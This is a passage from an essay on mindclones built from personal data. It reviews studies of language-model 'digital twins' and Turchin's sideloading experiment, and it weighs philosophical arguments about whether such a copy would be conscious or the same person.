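When the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. This fits Rothblatt's view that a person has few traits, but it may also mean that survey questions are too coarse to measure what the rest of the transcript adds. Almost every further hour of talk could matter for recording private memories, because a story about one holiday seldom reveals what happened on another.

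The personal data did not improve predictions of people's choices in the economic games. With the interview and survey answers, the model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 from demographic details and 0.28 from predicting the sample average for everyone. People's choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This is a problem for Terasem, because its questionnaires and diaries consist largely of what people say about themselves. Records of what they do, such as their everyday computer use, might help.

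### Testing twins on new questions

Language models that imitate particular people are often called digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a dataset for building them, with answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. Twins built from it were 87 percent as accurate at predicting answers withheld from them as people were at repeating their own answers when asked again. The test did not compare the twins with models given only demographic details.

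Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects from politics and privacy to creativity and luxury shopping. 1,784 people took part, and their twins answered the same questions. To score accuracy, the researchers took the average distance between the person's and the twin's answers as a share of the scale's range, and subtracted it from 1. If a person chose 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833.

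The full twins averaged 0.748 and models with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Models with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

The extra data did help the twins rank people. The average correlation between twins' and humans' answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic versions. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic versions might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point for each.

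On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they imitated. The answers also varied less than real people's, were more socially desirable, and reflected knowledge the people didn't have. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best average correlation they found with any set-up was 0.23.

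Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with a generic model on their own survey data. Their simulations, built from interviews and survey answers, agreed with the real person's answers 73 percent of the time and with the generic model's answers 64 percent. So a simulation built from rich data can resemble the person more than it resembles a generic model, at least on familiar questions about attitudes.

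The two studies differ in their models, their scoring and other ways, so no single cause explains the gap between them, but the kind of question probably matters a great deal. Park's survey-based simulations predicted some of a person's survey answers from that person's other answers to the same survey, and the interviews covered many of the same subjects. Peng's twins were tested on new material that was often very different from anything in their data, and a mindclone would also encounter a lot of new material in its life.

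### Sideloading

Alexey Turchin, a digital immortality researcher, has tried to make something closer to a full mindfile of himself. In *Sideloading* (2024), Turchin and Sitelew define the term as making a digital model of a living person and improving it through that person's feedback. They took the idea from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a dying man tries to leave his son a model of himself.

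Turchin wrote a file of facts about himself that was about 300,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). A second file of about 800,000 tokens held longer-term memories, mainly from 15 years of diaries. He added samples of his chat messages and about 30 general rules for playing a person. Some models could take in only part of this material at once. He added more facts when an answer contained a factual error, and rules or examples when it didn't sound like him.

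After about a month, Turchin estimated that the model got 70 percent of facts right, captured 20 percent of his "vibe" (his style and personality), and had almost no ability to produce original insights in his style. He also estimated that he had written down about 1,000 of a possible 10,000 pages of memories, judging partly by the length of famous memoirs. These are one man's rough estimates about a model of himself that ran on 2024 software, so they indicate where the difficulties lie more than how large they are.

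The model's general knowledge can do harm. Some versions portrayed Turchin as more aggressive and vulgar than he is and invented memories of vulgar acts. Turchin and Sitelew think stereotypes about his age and nationality overrode the facts in the file. On another occasion, the model traced his interest in transhumanism to events in kindergarten, an explanation he found logical but had never thought of.

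Turchin could reject the false memories because he was alive to read them. Terasem's developers would often work after the person had died, when friends could correct only what they knew about. Familiarity with a person makes imitations easier to detect. Turchin and Sitelew cite a 2024 study in which Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer as the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell his real answers from the generated ones more often than chance, while ordinary readers could not.

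### Private memories and later life

The large experiments measure how well a model predicts answers and choices, not whether it can recover private memories. Turchin's test covers facts about his life, and he even suggests asking about secrets such as passwords, but a model could hardly give a password that isn't in the file.

A better test would use memories that the person had deliberately left out of the mindfile. Before anyone built the model, the person would write these down and seal them, along with several plausible but false versions of each. The model would then choose one version of each memory. If it chose the true version more often than a model with only general knowledge of similar people, that would show the mindfile contains some information about memories that were never recorded in it.

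The experiments also provide little evidence about change over years. Park and colleagues waited two weeks before retesting people because few attitudes should shift in that time. A mindclone is supposed to last much longer, and the original person might have changed their politics, religion or friends in that time. Researchers could invite the 2024 participants back after ten years, give each simulation an account of what had happened to that person since, and check whether its answers had shifted in the same direction as the person's.

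## Would a mindclone be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Even if Terasem's developers succeeded in building a mindclone that said and did exactly what the original person would have, it would still be unclear whether the mindclone was conscious, meaning that there was something it was like to be it, as there is for a person with a headache. It would also be unclear whether it was the same person who made the mindfile. The roadmap lists these separately, as criteria 6b and 6c, and one can hold without the other. For example, identical twins are both conscious, but they are different people.

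### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers thinks a faithful emulation would be conscious. He leans towards functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. He says nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but the same is true of neurons. In his main argument, he imagines a surgeon replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with electronic parts.

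1. Each part responds to every input just as the old neuron did, so the rest of her brain carries on as before. If she said she was conscious before the procedure, she still says so afterwards.
2. Her consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain throughout.
3. It is unlikely to vanish suddenly. If replacing one large part ended it, the surgeon could replace that part in ten smaller steps instead. Repeating this would leave either a gradual fade or a single neuron, or less, that made the difference between full experience and none.
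4. It is unlikely to fade. Her vision might have turned black and white while she went on praising a red sunset and believing what she said, so she would be badly mistaken about her own experience.
5. Her consciousness therefore remains, and the fully electronic brain is conscious.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth collects several objections to the argument. One, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that it assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on the brain's material, replacing the woman's brain material would change her consciousness, and she might not notice.

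People can fail to notice large losses. Kenneth Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, describes stroke patients who lose the left side of their visual world, often without realising it. But these patients behave differently, because the stroke has damaged the brain systems they would use to detect the loss. In the replacement case, every such system works as before. The stroke cases therefore weaken step 4 but do not refute it.

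Other objections are to step 1. Seth cites the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who argue that what neurons do depends too closely on their chemistry for silicon to match. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing through cell membranes, so electronic parts would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. If the replacements behaved even slightly differently, the woman's behaviour might change too, and there would be less reason to think her consciousness had survived. Chalmers explicitly assumes that an exact functional isomorph is possible, but an emulation could be one only if the brain has the scale separation that the roadmap relies on.

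### Matching behaviour by other means

The argument doesn't extend to a mindclone, because mindware would have no part that corresponds to a particular neuron. The surgeon could try replacing a larger piece, such as the whole visual cortex, with a program that did the same job. But if the program's internal workings didn't match the brain's, the replacement couldn't be divided into smaller steps, and step 3 would fail. At the extreme, the surgeon would replace the entire brain at once with a program that matched only its inputs and outputs, and the case for consciousness would rest on behaviour alone.

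In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine meant to show that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. A typist can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. Programmers list every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep its answers convincing, they write them as one particular person, Block's Aunt Bertha. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it repeats the process with the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

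Block's machine could talk sensibly for an hour on any subject, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block was writing about intelligence, but if sensible conversation doesn't require thought, it is weak evidence of conscious experience.

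Nobody could build a machine like this. If the other person had just 1,000 possible things to type at each of 50 turns, the programmers would need replies for 10¹⁵⁰ different conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real mindclone would have to work out most of its answers, which counts in its favour. Block also doesn't require an intelligent being to process information as humans do. He imagines Martians whose psychology works quite differently and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So a mindclone might have a mind even though it is organised differently from a brain. But nobody can say whether mindware would be more like the Martians or the toaster without knowing how it would work.

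### What a panel's verdict would prove

In the 2012 account of Terasem's experiment, Rothblatt tries to avoid this problem. She argues that if the judges agree that the software mind is equivalent to the brain-based one, nobody needs to define consciousness, because the mindclone has whatever the original had.

This is partly fair. People have no instrument for detecting consciousness in one another and rely on what others say and do. However, a psychologist already knows that a patient has a human brain, and needs to judge only what state the patient is in. It is an open question whether a mindclone experiences anything at all. Block's machine would also pass a panel's assessment if its list of conversations were long enough.

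Rothblatt also admits that the panel would be comparing software with a person's digital traces, not with the person. A favourable verdict would therefore show only that the mindclone matches the mindfile. To conclude that the original person's consciousness had returned, one would also have to assume that the mindfile matches the person and that anything that behaves like a conscious person is conscious. The panel would test neither assumption, and Block's machine gives reason to doubt the second even if the first is true.

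### Could a digital computer be conscious at all?

On some theories, neither proposal would produce a conscious mind, however accurate the copy. Seth defends biological naturalism, by which he means that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doubts that a program running on a digital computer could be conscious. But he doesn't think life has to be based on carbon, and he allows that engineers might one day build a conscious artefact if it were enough like a living thing.

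Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on different machines. Seth sees no such division between program and hardware in the brain, where a neuron's signalling is tied to keeping the cell alive. Digital computation also depends only on the order of its steps, whereas precise timing and continuous electric fields may matter in a brain. A computer could simulate these, but only approximately. Seth says these considerations make it less plausible that computation is sufficient for consciousness, but don't disprove it.

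Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, also gives a negative answer for ordinary computers. The theory identifies consciousness with Φ (phi), a measure of how far the parts of a physical system constrain one another's past and future states as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Φ depends on the physical circuitry, whatever program it is running. Conventional computer chips have very little integration of this kind, so neither an emulation nor a mindclone running on them would have more than a trace of consciousness. A machine whose circuits were physically connected like a brain's might be more conscious. A brain scan, unlike a mindfile, could provide the wiring plan for such a machine.

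Functionalists reply that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but as the LessWrong discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out, a simulated calculator really adds. Chalmers explains that being wet depends on a substance, while being a computer depends only on organisation. He puts consciousness in the second group because of the replacement argument. The examples alone can't settle the matter, since both sides agree about storms and calculators but disagree about which of them consciousness resembles.

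In another reply, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, the mathematician and philosopher Johannes Kleiner accepts that the features Seth emphasises might matter but argues that most of them might not be unique to living systems. If he is right, engineers might be able to build them into a machine, though probably not into an ordinary computer running mindware.

### Does it matter what caused the resemblance?

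A conscious mindclone might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even if the twin survived. So showing that a copy has the same kinds of experiences as the original doesn't show that it is the same person.

On biological theories of identity, people survive only if their brain or body does, so neither proposal would preserve the person. Psychological theories are more favourable, and the best-known version is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two stages of a life are directly connected if, for example, the later one remembers what the earlier one did or carries out its intentions. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being eight, but each day of her life has many such links to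 the day before. Together, these links form overlapping chains that make her psychologically continuous with the child.

Parfit considered three views of what must cause this continuity. The strictest requires the normal cause, which is the continued existence of enough of the brain. A looser view accepts any reliable cause, and the loosest accepts any cause at all. Parfit favoured the loosest, arguing that the effect is what matters. For example, a patient who is completely cured by a treatment that rarely works is as well off as if the treatment were reliable.

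An emulation fails on the strictest view but could pass on the other two, since a good scan would copy the brain's structure whether or not the person knew what was there. A mindfile also has a causal link to the person who made it. An event can lead to a memory, then a diary entry, and finally a memory in the mindclone. But it is hard to call this a reliable cause, because what reaches the mindclone depends on what people notice, what they are willing to admit and how they like to see themselves. Someone who always describes quarrels as the other person's fault will pass on that description, which may differ from what they remember.

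Another problem, even on Parfit's loosest view, is that a mindclone could behave exactly like the original person and still have gaps in psychological continuity. To behave exactly like the woman whose mindfile omits her childhood house fire, a mindclone would have to talk about the fire, and it could get the story right only by a lucky guess. The fire would have played no part in causing the apparent memory, so the memory wouldn't connect the mindclone to her past.

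Hayworth, who advocates preserving brains for later uploading, takes a view of the self that strongly favours emulation. He identifies a person with everything they have learned, including facts, events, skills and ways of perceiving, which he says is stored mostly in the brain's connections. He points out that surgeons sometimes cool a patient's brain to about 10°C, which stops neurons from communicating for up to an hour, and that these patients recover and lead normal lives. If they are still the same people, survival doesn't require unbroken brain activity. A mindfile would hold only part of what Hayworth thinks makes a person, because few people could write down how they recognise a friend's walk or keep their balance.

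### If the original is still alive

Making a mindfile doesn't harm the person, so a mindclone could start running while its original was still alive. Suppose a woman met her mindclone, and it shared her opinions and said it remembered her wedding. Most people would probably say that she was still herself and the mindclone was somebody else.

A brain scan that left the brain intact would raise the same difficulty. Chalmers calls the original person BioDave and the upload DigiDave. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could make DigiDave Dave. The argument therefore also casts doubt on whether Dave would survive a destructive scan, even though only the upload would remain.

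One possible solution is the closest-continuer theory, on which people survive as whichever later being is most closely related to them. If the woman died on Tuesday, the mindclone would be someone else on Monday and become her on Tuesday, although nothing in the software had changed. Many people find it hard to accept that survival could depend on what happens to somebody else.

If the woman and the mindclone were both the person who began the mindfile, they would be identical to each other, yet one can have a toothache while the other doesn't. Chalmers thinks the optimist should instead treat the case as fission, an idea he takes from Parfit. If surgeons separated the two halves of a brain and each half lived on in its own body, neither resulting person would be identical to the original, but Parfit held that the original would still have what matters in survival, twice over. This account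 suits an exact emulation better than a mindclone, whose connection to the original depends on what went into the file.

In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, Rothblatt (2012) argues that several revived versions of a person can share a single identity. She says people already change a great deal over twenty years, and are often "of two minds", while remaining one person. She thinks most versions would want to stay legally one person. Any that didn't could ask a court for a separate identity, much as couples divorce, and psychologists would certify that they had become different enough.

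Rothblatt also suggests that someone revived from a mindfile may never have died. Death is the irreversible loss of brain function, and in her view the most important functions would have come back. A person with a mechanical heart is still alive, so she asks why the same shouldn't be true of a person with a mechanical brain.

The comparison with being in two minds is weak because someone torn between two jobs is aware of both wishes and has to make one decision, while two mindclones running separately needn't know what the other is thinking. The comparison with replacing a heart assumes that the patient is still there to receive the new organ, but whether the person is still there is the point in dispute. Courts could decide who owns the woman's house, but whether she has survived can't sensibly depend on what a copy asks a judge for years later.

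### From gradual replacement to Einstein

Chalmers also uses gradual replacement to argue for survival. If engineers replaced 1 percent of Dave's brain each month, it would be hard to name the month in which he died. They could then replace it over hours, or seconds, and eventually all at once. Opponents can answer that identity depends on the intermediate stages. A ship plausibly remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one, whereas a duplicate built from scratch arguably doesn't count as the same ship. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before an instant, destructive version. A mindclone has no intermediate stages, and it is built from a person's records rather than from their brain.

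Chalmers nevertheless thinks it plausible that a person would survive reconstructive uploading if and only if they would survive other forms of non-gradual uploading. An optimist would compare a reconstructed Einstein to Einstein waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would consider him at best a copy. Reconstruction from brain scans differs from ordinary uploading mainly in the delay, so it makes sense to treat the two alike. But Chalmers is asking about a functional isomorph of Einstein. Someone could consistently accept that Einstein would survive as a functional isomorph and deny that he would survive as a mindclone that merely behaved like him.

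### What participants and philosophers have been asked

Terasem's two consent forms give participants different impressions of who the mindclone would be. The CyBeRev form refers to preserving "my individual consciousness", which fits Rothblatt's claim that the person continues. The LifeNaut form refers to "new legally independent persons", which suggests someone else. The two can be reconciled, since Rothblatt allows that a revived person might receive a new birth certificate. But people who make a mindfile hoping to wake up as a mindclone need to know whether the project promises that or only a successor.

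Philosophers are mostly doubtful even about emulation. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers whether a person would survive if a digital emulation replaced their brain. Of about 1,000 who answered, 54 percent accepted or leaned towards "death" and 27 percent towards "survival". They were less pessimistic about a teletransporter that rebuilds the body from new matter, with 40 percent choosing death and 35 percent survival. The difference may reflect doubts about whether software can be conscious. On a separate question, 39 percent thought some future AI systems would be conscious and 27 percent rejected the idea.

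Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited to the survey completed it, and it didn't ask about mindfiles. Support for survival as a mindclone would probably be lower, because nearly all the objections to emulation also apply to mindclones, but the argument from gradual replacement doesn't.
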